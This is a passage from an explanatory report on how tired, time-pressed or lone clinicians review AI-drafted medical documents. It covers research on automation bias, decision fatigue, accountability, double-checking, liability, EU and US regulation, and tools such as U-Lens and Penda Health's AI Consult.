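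AI also made hurried participants more accurate on average. Without AI, the countdown increased their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. With AI, the average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. People with AI and a ten-second limit therefore did slightly better than people with neither. But a hospital that looked only at the average error would not see that when participants crossed the cut-off to agree with the AI, the change was for the worse 38 times out of 67.

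In a further analysis of the same experiment, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied how far the AI's figure pulled people's answers towards it. One common measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist's own estimate is 20%, the AI's is 40%, and she settles on 30%, the weight she gave the AI's advice is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. On a closely related measure, which gives the same number whenever the final answer lies between the two estimates, participants averaged 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. The difference was statistically significant but small. In the example, it would move the final answer from 29.8% to 31%.

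The later analysis also found that the AI's estimate influenced participants' final estimates nearly as much as their own first estimates did, and more when time was short. Participants relied on the AI's estimate less if they had more professional experience or had been more confident when working alone.

When a reviewer remembers a different figure from the one in the draft, she usually can't split the difference, even though the average of two independent guesses tends to be better than either. If the draft says 50 mg and she remembers 25 mg, she can't sign for 37.5 mg. She has to accept the draft's figure, trust her memory or look it up, and the deadline makes looking it up less attractive.

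Earlier experiments have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on a machine. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment that found more reliance and a 2022 one that found less. The difference may partly be due to how long the machine's advice takes to use. A pathologist can read a single percentage in a moment, but a two-page draft takes minutes, so a hurried doctor may ignore the draft instead of following it.

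No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given readers different amounts of time to check a language model's text. Tabach's study offers only a hint. When judges answered within about 10.6 seconds, they picked the unwarned writer's text 51.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 43% to 45% when they took longer. The faster judges may have missed whatever the slower ones noticed, but judges chose their own pace, and those who answered quickly may have cared less.

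### The dispute over decision fatigue

Many doctors believe that their judgement gets worse over a shift, and many studies seem to support them. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, describe decision fatigue as a gradual move towards decisions that take less mental effort. If it affects reviewers, we would expect them to sign more unchecked drafts late in a shift, because signing takes less effort than checking.

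The best-known medical example is a 2014 study by Jeffrey Linder and colleagues, who found that primary care physicians became more likely to prescribe antibiotics as a shift went on. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* gives the usual explanation that a prescription satisfies the patient, keeps the visit short and takes less thought. It also cites a study that found more opioid prescriptions for back pain by the end of the day, and the finding that Israeli parole boards were more favourable early in the day and after lunch.

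But patients who come late in the day may differ from those who come early. Someone who gets worse during the morning may take the last appointment and need the antibiotic more. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) examined calls to a Swedish telephone advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone. The nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. Fatigue could explain the increase, but so could changes in callers' problems over the day and the closing of local clinics in the evening.

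Andersson and colleagues avoided this problem by studying calls from the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. Calls went to the nurses in an almost random order, so tired and fresh nurses dealt with the same kinds of callers at the same time. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for about half an hour and taken four. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after breaks. They published their predictions and methods before they had access to the data, so they couldn't search it for whichever pattern looked like fatigue.

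They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings and would more often choose the rating they usually gave for that type of problem. The data supported neither prediction. Nurses near the end of a shift rated calls only 0.07 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, and the differences around breaks were small and opposite to those predicted. In each of the four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

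The full data set had 231,076 calls, but the comparison between shifts used 9,648 and the comparison around breaks used fewer than 4,000. These samples were still large enough to detect a fairly modest effect. Emil Persson, one of the researchers, had earlier reported that an orthopaedic clinic scheduled surgery for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift but about 20% of the last ones. The new study was designed to detect an effect half that size.

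The Swedish study is more convincing than the time-of-day findings because it compared tired and fresh people doing the same work. Its results make it less likely that an ordinary working day pushes clinicians towards easy options in general. However, it didn't measure whether the ratings were correct. A tired nurse could rate some calls too high and others too low without changing her average or choosing her usual rating more often. The nurses also had a caller on the line to keep them engaged and software to guide their questions. The main comparison took place in the afternoon, so it has little bearing on the effects of a night without sleep.

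For checking, accuracy would be a better measure than the type of decision. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, 13 of them from healthcare. It includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts, who were less accurate when they issued many forecasts in a day. Researchers can compare forecasts with actual earnings, so forecast accuracy is closer to a catch rate than a count of antibiotic prescriptions is. But the busiest days may also have the hardest forecasts, and the studies of doctors have the same problem.

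### Fatigue in doctors' notes

Researchers have also looked for fatigue in what doctors write. The University of Chicago's *Can a Doctor's Notes Reveal When They're Tired?* describes a 2025 study by Chao-Chun Hsu, Ziad Obermeyer and Chenhao Tan, who analysed more than 129,000 notes from emergency departments. They trained a model to recognise notes by physicians who had worked on at least five of the previous seven days. The notes it associated with fatigue had more predictable wording, fewer first-person pronouns and fewer phrases such as "I think". It also gave higher fatigue scores to notes from overnight shifts and from periods with many patients, which suggests that it had learned something about tiredness as well as the shift rota.

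With each step up in predicted fatigue, the share of heart attack tests that found one was also 19% lower. If ten in 100 tests would normally find a heart attack, about eight would at the higher score. This suggests that tired physicians were worse at choosing whom to test. It doesn't show how many heart attacks they missed, and a crowded department could have affected both the writing and the testing.

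The researchers then scored notes that language models had written, and these scored 74% higher for fatigue than the physicians' own. Software doesn't get tired, so the high score probably reflects how formulaic AI-written notes are. Language models choose likely next words, and the fatigue model treats predictable wording as one sign of fatigue. According to TechTarget's *Machine learning unlocks insights into physician fatigue*, the physicians' notes date from 2010 to 2012, so the fatigue model was trained on notes written long before AI scribes.

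A hospital therefore couldn't use this kind of score to identify doctors who are too tired to check drafts properly, because a lightly edited draft would look "tired" whoever signed it. Formulaic wording may also make it harder for the next reader to recognise a judgement. A colleague who reads "I think this is viral" can see that it is a judgement and may question it, but she has less reason to question a draft that says "viral infection".

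### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured how many errors a tired clinician working alone catches in a long AI-written draft. Any estimate of how much worse the night doctor's review is at 4 a.m. is an extrapolation from studies of students, pathologists or telephone nurses.

Researchers could run such an experiment by planting errors in draft discharge summaries and having the same clinicians review them under different conditions. To separate the effects, they would need to test clinicians at 4 a.m. both with and without a long sleep the day before, have them review some drafts at the start of a session and others two hours in, and set a time limit for half the drafts.

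If the catch rate fell from 50% to 40%, researchers would need about 380 errors in each condition to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At four errors per draft, that is about 95 drafts in each condition, or roughly 16 hours of reading at ten minutes per draft. Twenty clinicians could split that reading and each finish in under an hour. But if errors were as rare as the serious ones in Taylor's pilot, which affected 5.3% of the rated notes, researchers would need more than 7,000 drafts in each condition.

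## Does being the only person responsible make people check better?

Being the only person responsible can make people check better, but mainly when they expect to answer for the accuracy of their work and have the means to check it. A second reader often helps less than expected, because people tend to check less when they know somebody else is checking too. Most of this evidence comes from simulated cockpits and control rooms, and no published experiment seems to have compared people reviewing AI-written drafts alone with people reviewing them in pairs.

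*Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, distinguishes responsibility, which is mostly the duty to complete a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify one's decisions. The night doctor is responsible for the discharge summary because nobody else is there to sign it, but how accountable she feels depends on whether she expects anyone to ask her about it later.

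### Answering for accuracy

In 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report an event and sometimes gave a wrong instruction. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer mistakes from relying on the aid than students who weren't held accountable for anything. Holding students accountable for how fast they responded or how well they steered did not reduce these mistakes.

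This matters for the night doctor because she answers for several things at once. If she holds up the discharge, the manager who needs the bed will ask her about it within minutes. If she leaves a wrong dose in the summary, someone may ask her about it weeks later, or never. So although she is formally accountable for accuracy, she may feel more accountable for speed.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that accountability makes people think more carefully only when they know before deciding that they will be held accountable, don't know which answer their audience would like to hear, and expect questions about how they reached the decision, not just about how it turned out. A hospital that waits for complaints doesn't meet the last condition, since complaints usually start with a bad outcome. It would come closer if a senior doctor picked a few signed summaries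 each month and asked the reviewers how they had checked them.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat, using an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable. The accountable students may have looked harder at the screen instead of following the aid. But if the four groups were the same size, each had only 13 students, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

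Professional pilots responded differently from students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and told some of them that they would be accountable. Being told this had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more often.

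The extra instruction may have added little because pilots already feel accountable every time they fly. The same may be true of doctors, who know that they answer for what they sign. If so, a hospital would gain little from an on-screen reminder. Conscientiousness could also explain the link between feeling accountable and double-checking, since a conscientious pilot is likely to do both.

### When two people check the same thing

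If two reviewers each catch half the errors, and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 75%. In experiments, pairs have often caught well below 75%.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They had to steer a simulated aircraft and respond to gauges and map markers. An automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Although the students knew that the gauges and map were always right, on average they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Working in pairs made no significant difference to either number.

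However, the second students also had to solve 75 multiplication problems while they watched the instruments, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A colleague who reads a draft with nothing else to do might be more useful, but a ward at night is unlikely to have one.

Skitka also tested simple remedies. Students who had learned about the two kinds of mistake beforehand followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each one significantly reduced this number.

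In 2001, Mosier and colleagues published a repeat of the test with professional aircrews. Automation bias persisted in the crews, and neither training nor prompts to verify reduced it. Skitka notes that this companion study had no pilots working alone, so the researchers had to compare the crews with single pilots from earlier work. The study is therefore better evidence that two trained people can make these mistakes together than of how much difference the second person makes.

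*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) more directly compares people who check alone with people who check with a partner. Participants had several tasks, including cross-checking an automated system. Those who had a partner and expected the researchers to evaluate only the team's result did fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than those working alone. Even when Cymek combined what both partners had found, the teams did no better than one person.

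Other participants had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance. They checked about as well as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than a single person did. So people seem to have relaxed because nobody could tell who had missed something, not simply because they had a partner.

*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* reports a similar result from an experiment at the Technical University of Berlin. Participants who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same process cross-checked it less than those who worked alone, and were more likely to miss unexpected failures.

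People tend to put less effort into a task when they work in a group, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 study in which people made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone.

Some of this relaxation may be reasonable. In the earlier "lives with his daughter" example, a check was worth 27 seconds of a doctor's time. If a colleague would catch half of these errors anyway, the check is worth only about 13 seconds, and the doctor has a better use for her time. But the colleague can reason the same way, and then each relies on a check that the other has skipped.

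Cymek's figures also suggest that loafing isn't the whole explanation. Suppose two reviewers would each catch 50% of errors alone, but each catches 25% fewer when they work together, or 37.5%. If their misses were still independent, they would catch 1 − (0.625 × 0.625), or about 61%, which is better than one person. If they always missed the same errors, they would catch only 37.5%, which is worse. A pair that only equals one person is somewhere between these two cases, so the partners probably overlooked many of the same failures. (If people working alone caught nearly everything, a pair would have had little room to improve.)

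Two reviewers of an AI draft would probably miss some of the same errors too. The doctors in the paediatric trial removed most of the unsupported statements but left most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations, and a second doctor might well have done the same.

### Double checks on hospital wards

In many hospitals, two nurses must verify the patient and the medicine before one of them gives a high-risk drug. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse and 2.12 with two. The second nurse prevented about one error per 1,160 medicines. If each second check takes a minute, preventing one error takes about 19 hours of work, which may be worthwhile for chemotherapy but probably not for paracetamol.

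*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, points out that a signature for a double check doesn't prove that two people checked independently. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose before hearing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse says "that's 25 mg, isn't it?" and the second agrees. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give medicines to children in an Australian hospital and reported in 2021 that almost none of the required double checks were independent. The primed checks were not associated with fewer errors than a check by one nurse.

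An AI draft primes the reviewer in much the same way, because she sees its answer before she opens the chart. If a first reviewer has already approved the draft, a second reviewer who disagrees has to contradict both the draft and the first reviewer.

The reviewer may even treat the software as a partner. In another of Skitka's experiments, students with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same events. Those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more mistakes. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the night doctor, though solely responsible and with no colleague on the ward, could loaf if she feels that the software is checking too.

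### What a lone reviewer lacks

The night doctor has no colleague she can leave the checking to, but she also has no one who would see the draft differently. A doctor from the day team would remember that the radiologist had phoned about a nodule in the man's lung, and might notice that the summary didn't mention it. Rereading the draft an hour later wouldn't help the night doctor notice the omission, because she doesn't know about the call.

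She has nobody to ask, either. When she doubts that the new tablet caused the dizziness, the quickest check would be to ask the person who wrote the chart entry, which would take ten seconds. That person isn't there, so she can search the chart, wake a consultant, delete the line or sign it as it stands. Waking a consultant over one line of a discharge summary may seem excessive to her, especially if she is junior.

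Interruptions are also harder for her to avoid. If her pager goes off while she is comparing medication lists, no colleague can take the call, and she may resume on the wrong line. In a 2018 study, Westbrook and colleagues observed emergency physicians in Australia and found that they made more prescribing errors when interrupted. The review of nurses' double-checking lists frequent interruptions, high workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons nurses skip the check.

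Little research covers clinicians who work alone at night, and it doesn't isolate the effect of working alone on checking. Laura Petersen and colleagues found in 1994 that patients at a Boston hospital who suffered a preventable injury were more likely than similar patients to have been under the care of a doctor from another team at the time. Like the night doctor, these covering doctors often work at night and know the patients less well. But the study is old and looked at care in general, not at checking documents. The figures on solo lawyers in court filings don't show whether sole responsibility improves checking either.

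Accountability can't replace these missing resources. In the earlier ten-minute example, the night doctor had time to check only 26 of the summary's 60 claims. If she expects to answer for the summary's accuracy, she may use all ten minutes instead of signing after one read. But reading it and checking every claim would take her more than 18 minutes.

Beyond that point, more pressure could make her refuse to sign, which protects her but may leave the family doctor without a summary. It could also make her more anxious about signing without making her check more.

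### Who answers for a wrong draft

Medical regulators generally hold doctors responsible. The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the American boards that license and discipline physicians. Under its April 2024 policy, according to Ashoo, physicians are ultimately responsible for using AI and "should be held accountable for any harms that occur." The federation accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how an AI system reached its output, but still expects them to interpret the output and justify their own decisions.

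The policy is guidance for the boards and doesn't decide lawsuits. In a negligence case, a patient usually has to show that the doctor's care fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused the harm, so a doctor is not automatically liable for every error she misses. Her employer may have to pay for her negligence, or may be at fault itself if it left too few doctors on duty. The details vary by country and by American state, and courts have had few chances to apply these principles to AI-drafted notes.

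The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that when a complex automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. She called this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here a human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators made serious mistakes and received much of the blame, but a light on their control panel had misled them. It showed that the plant had sent a signal to close a valve, not that the valve had closed.

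Tom Lawton, an intensive care doctor in England, and colleagues made a similar argument about medicine in 2024. They warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks", held legally responsible for an AI system's recommendations without enough understanding or control of them. In their view, the usual arrangement limits the clinician to quickly checking the machine's output but leaves her legally accountable for the result.

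This argument applies to some errors in drafts better than others. If the night doctor leaves 50 mg in the summary when the medication list has 25 mg, a 15-second check would have revealed the mistake, so she had real control over it. It seems fair to expect her to answer for that. If she misses the lung nodule, which appears once in four days of chart entries, the hospital that gave her ten minutes had at least as much control as she did. So did whoever chose software that leaves out incidental findings.

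Those who favour naming one responsible person can reply that the patient needs someone who can stop a bad document. The software company has never seen him, and the hospital as an institution can't read his chart. The family doctor also needs someone to call if the dose looks odd. Sharing responsibility may also make everyone check less carefully. Cymek's results support this, since people with a partner checked properly only when they expected individual feedback.

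This is a good argument for having a named reviewer, but it doesn't show that she should carry all the liability. She can answer for the checks she could reasonably have made, while the hospital answers for her workload and the vendor for known faults in its software. A doctor with no liability would have less reason to check, but if she carries all of it, the hospital and the vendor have less reason to fix the problems only they can fix.

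The hospital also decides what happens to any time the software saves. HealthDay (2026) quotes Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at the American health system Kaiser Permanente, who worries that managers will schedule more patients because they expect an AI scribe to save time. He would then have more notes to correct and less time to correct them, but he would still be responsible for getting them right. Kaiser says it doesn't require clinicians to use AI.

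### The EU's rules on oversight

The European Union's AI Act puts part of the duty on the companies that build and use AI. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and override it. The article also names automation bias and requires that the system enable overseers to stay aware of it.

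Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. The doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse with faulty advice despite their AI course, and training about automation bias didn't help the aircrews in the 2001 study. Article 26 may be more useful to a lone reviewer, because it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't set a minimum review time, but a hospital might struggle to argue that it supports a reviewer who has only ten minutes at 4 a.m. to do the check.

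Article 14 requires paired checking in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely, for example by matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. At least two qualified people must generally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Requiring separate checks is important, given how rarely nurses' double checks are independent.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them from their original dates of August 2026 and August 2027, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Duties for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed that these duties should no longer apply directly to most medical devices.

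Many note-drafting tools may fall outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage but not clinical documentation, so a scribe would normally count as high-risk only if it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body. Software that only records and summarises a consultation may not be such a device, but software that also suggests diagnoses or treatments probably is, because its output is meant to inform medical decisions. The classification depends largely on the manufacturer's stated purpose, so different legal requirements could apply to two scribes that write nearly identical notes.

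### The American rule on testing health records

The US federal government has reduced its requirements to test electronic health record systems with users. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC) sets the standards for certified systems, and hospitals and doctors without one risk lower Medicare payments.

The older rules required developers to use "user-centred design", which includes testing products with doctors and nurses, and to report the results. In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping this requirement and many others. Raj Ratwani, who studies how clinicians use technology at MedStar Health, told HealthDay that poorly designed records lead to mistakes. For example, a doctor who wants to order Tylenol may see 30 versions with different doses and purposes. Supporters of the proposal said the old rules burdened developers and held back innovation.

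ONC published its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC removed 14 of the 60 certification criteria, after proposing to remove 34.

ONC kept the design requirement but made it much weaker. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), developers now only have to attest that they meet it. They no longer have to run the final round of user tests or report the results.

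Ratwani said in May 2026 that no federal safeguard existed to vet AI scribe software, so the rule doesn't directly remove a safety test for it. But the night doctor checks her draft against the record system. If the system's medication list is hard to read, a 15-second check may take a minute or give the wrong answer.

ONC also stopped requiring developers to provide "model cards", which describe how a decision-support tool was built and tested. It said most clinicians didn't use this information. That is believable, since a doctor with ten minutes for a summary won't read about training data. But a hospital could still use the information when choosing a product, and the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirement.

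Hospitals that want test results or model cards will now have to ask for them in their contracts. A large hospital system may have enough bargaining power to get them, but a doctor in solo practice probably doesn't. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) predicts further changes, because ONC has started work on its next rule and could propose it before the end of 2026.

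## What should a tired reader see first, and how much?

A reader with only a few minutes should first see the statements where checking prevents the most harm per minute, and should be able to get to the rest of the text easily. The arithmetic behind this ranking is simple, but there is little evidence for it. The closest experiment was a laboratory study with 18 participants, and no study seems to have tested such a ranking on clinicians who review AI-written drafts.

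### Ten statements and time for three checks

The rule for deciding whether a check is worth making can also put checks in order, if we divide the expected benefit by the time:

priority = chance of error × chance that the check finds it × harm avoided ÷ checking time

Suppose the night doctor has one minute before her next patient arrives, enough for three quick checks. The table lists ten statements from her draft. The numbers are invented, and harm is again measured in minutes of a doctor's work.

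| Statement in the draft | Chance it is wrong | Chance a check finds the error | Harm avoided (minutes) | Checking time (minutes) | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No known drug allergies | 3% | 90% | 1,000 | 0.5 | 54 |
| Blood-pressure tablet, 50 mg daily | 2% | 95% | 600 | 0.25 | 46 |
| Metformin, 500 mg twice daily | 2% | 95% | 300 | 0.25 | 23 |
| Chest X-ray in six weeks | 5% | 80% | 400 | 1 | 16 |
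| Antibiotics for three more days | 4% | 90% | 200 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Normal potassium at discharge | 1% | 95% | 100 | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Dizziness caused by the new tablet | 30% | 20% | 100 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Stopped smoking in 2010 | 20% | 50% | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Felt better by the third day | 15% | 60% | 5 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Lives with his daughter | 5% | 90% | 10 | 4 | 0.1 |

The first three checks take exactly one minute and save 44 minutes on average.

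Suppose the software ranks the statements only by uncertainty, and its estimates of the chance of error are perfect. She would then start with the statements about the dizziness, the smoking and the third day. Those checks take nine minutes and save about seven, so she would do better to skip them. If she spent nine minutes following the priority order instead, she would check the first seven statements and save 74 minutes.

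A model's uncertainty is still useful, because the chance of error is part of the formula. But the statements with the highest uncertainty are often vague ones that matter little or take a long time to check.

The order also depends on what is scarce. If she could make only three checks but had plenty of time for each, she should rank them by total benefit. Checking the chest X-ray would then replace checking the metformin, because it saves 16 minutes on average instead of about six.

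Nobody knows the true numbers, but rough ones may be enough. If a wrong allergy statement were only a third as likely as the table assumes, it would fall from first place to third and she would still check it. A hospital could simply decide that allergies, doses and follow-up come before social history, and let the software adjust the order within each group. The hospital would need to allow for exceptions in the social history, such as a daughter who gives the man his tablets.

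### U-Lens and a budget of five checks

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool of the same name that ranks the doubtful parts of a long AI-written answer. The tool estimates the probability that each piece of text is factually supported, using signals that a language model produces as it writes. A list beside the answer shows the text least likely to be supported first. The tool can mark a word, a sentence or a whole passage, and it also marks statements that seem to conflict. Clicking on an item opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it.

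The 18 participants were 18 to 26 years old and used chatbots regularly. Each reviewed two answers of the same type, either biographies, accounts of events or scientific explanations. They had to imagine they were preparing the material for a teammate on a group assignment, and they could make five checks on each answer. For most checks they opened a Wikipedia page, but they could also question an AI model. They had U-Lens for one answer, and for the other they saw only a label on each sentence that rated its support as low, medium or high. Both versions used the same method to estimate support.

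| Average result | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Time per check | 3.5 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| Checks wasted on text with no error (of five) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements about the checked text | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Effort (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Frustration (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 2.6 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgements. With U-Lens, participants also wrote better notes for their teammate, which scored 3.6 out of 5 compared with 2.8. They did not feel significantly less hurried.

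U-Lens therefore helped people decide where to look, but it's less clear that it helped them judge what they found. Nearly everything participants checked with U-Lens was a real error, yet they still got more than a quarter of their judgements wrong. The accuracy gain of ten percentage points could be real, since 18 people are too few to detect a modest difference.

The experiment also can't show how much of the benefit came from the ranking. U-Lens marked smaller pieces of text than the labels did and explained each doubt, and either difference could have saved time. One participant said a low-confidence label on a sentence had left him wondering what exactly was in question. But eight of the 18 said the explanations were too long or repetitive.

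Errors were common in these answers because Mei and colleagues had excluded nearly flawless ones. Frequent errors make it easier to avoid wasting checks on correct statements. But in a clinic, most of the statements at the top of the list would probably be correct.

U-Lens also doesn't account for how much harm an error could cause, so it would give a birthplace and an insulin dose the same priority if they were equally likely to be wrong. Participants had a limited number of checks but no strict deadline, and none of them was checking a patient's record on shift. At 2.7 minutes per check, the night doctor could finish only three in her ten minutes. A hospital might not be able to use the method, because it needs internal signals from the language model that a commercial product may not provide.

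### Alert fatigue

A pop-up warning interrupts the reader, so it is harder to miss than a ranked list, which she sees only when she chooses to look. But interruptions lead to alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings after many irrelevant ones.

Hospitals have this problem with software that warns doctors when two drugs may interact. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 such warnings in 2020, or 92%. Overriding a warning doesn't always mean ignoring it. The physicians' most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%) as recommended.

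Many warnings also deserve to be dismissed. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that only one warning in eleven was judged to justify action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the interaction or it wasn't relevant. A doctor who dismissed every warning unread would be right ten times out of eleven, so even a sensible doctor could develop this dangerous habit. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, warn that too many alerts may lead doctors to override the important ones too.

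Software that flags doubtful statements in drafts could easily have the same effect. In Taylor's pilot, 5.3% of the rated notes contained a serious error. If software flagged ten statements in every note, doctors would see nearly 200 flags for each note with a serious error, even if the software caught every serious error.

One remedy is to grade warnings by severity. In 2009, Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, doctors accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the hospital that graded its warnings, compared with 34% at the other.

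But the first hospital's software also blocked the most dangerous combinations, so its doctors had little choice. The 100% figure shows that blocking works, but it is weaker evidence of what a red label would do alone. Other differences between the hospitals may also have mattered. Paterno still concluded that grading raised compliance, and *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* calls grading by severity a promising approach for this reason.

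Designers still have to decide what counts as severe. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus on how many severity levels a system should have. It also notes that companies that compile interaction lists have to grade the general case because they don't know the individual patient. Software that compares a draft with a patient's chart could adjust the grade to the patient, for example by treating a wrong dose of a kidney-damaging drug as more serious if the patient's kidneys are already failing.

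### Green, yellow and red in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a graded system called AI Consult. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship but is not a doctor. The clinical officers write their own notes and GPT-4o checks them for problems. This is the reverse of a person reviewing an AI's draft, but both raise the problem of when to interrupt.

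*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checks a patient's record while the clinician fills it in. When she finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to the model. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which she can open or ignore. Red means a possible safety problem and opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still leave her decision unchanged.

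Penda worked out the details by trial and error. In an early version, the model ran only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Red warnings about incomplete histories appeared so often that Penda relaxed the threshold, but missing vital signs still triggered a red warning.

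The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had it, then rated the records of 5,666 visits. After a first month to get used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 32% fewer errors in taking histories than those without it, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. That is about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14.

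These results may be somewhat too favourable. The raters saw only the written records, and the tool prompted clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and helped write it. Visits with the tool took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

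In the first month, the tool reduced treatment errors by only about 4%, which could have been chance. Clinicians who saw its red warnings left the problems unresolved almost as often as clinicians who didn't see them. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches, discussed real cases in training sessions, and showed each clinician how often she left a warning unresolved compared with her peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

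Korom and colleagues credit this active rollout for much of the improvement. It probably helped, but during the first month Penda also made the software faster and its warnings more relevant. Either change could have led clinicians to act on more warnings.

A later trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a patient returning with the same symptoms or needing emergency care. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure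 were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference could easily have been due to chance.

The tool did improve what clinicians wrote. A panel of family physicians was more likely to rate the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan highly when the clinician had the tool. The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could have missed a smaller benefit to patients.

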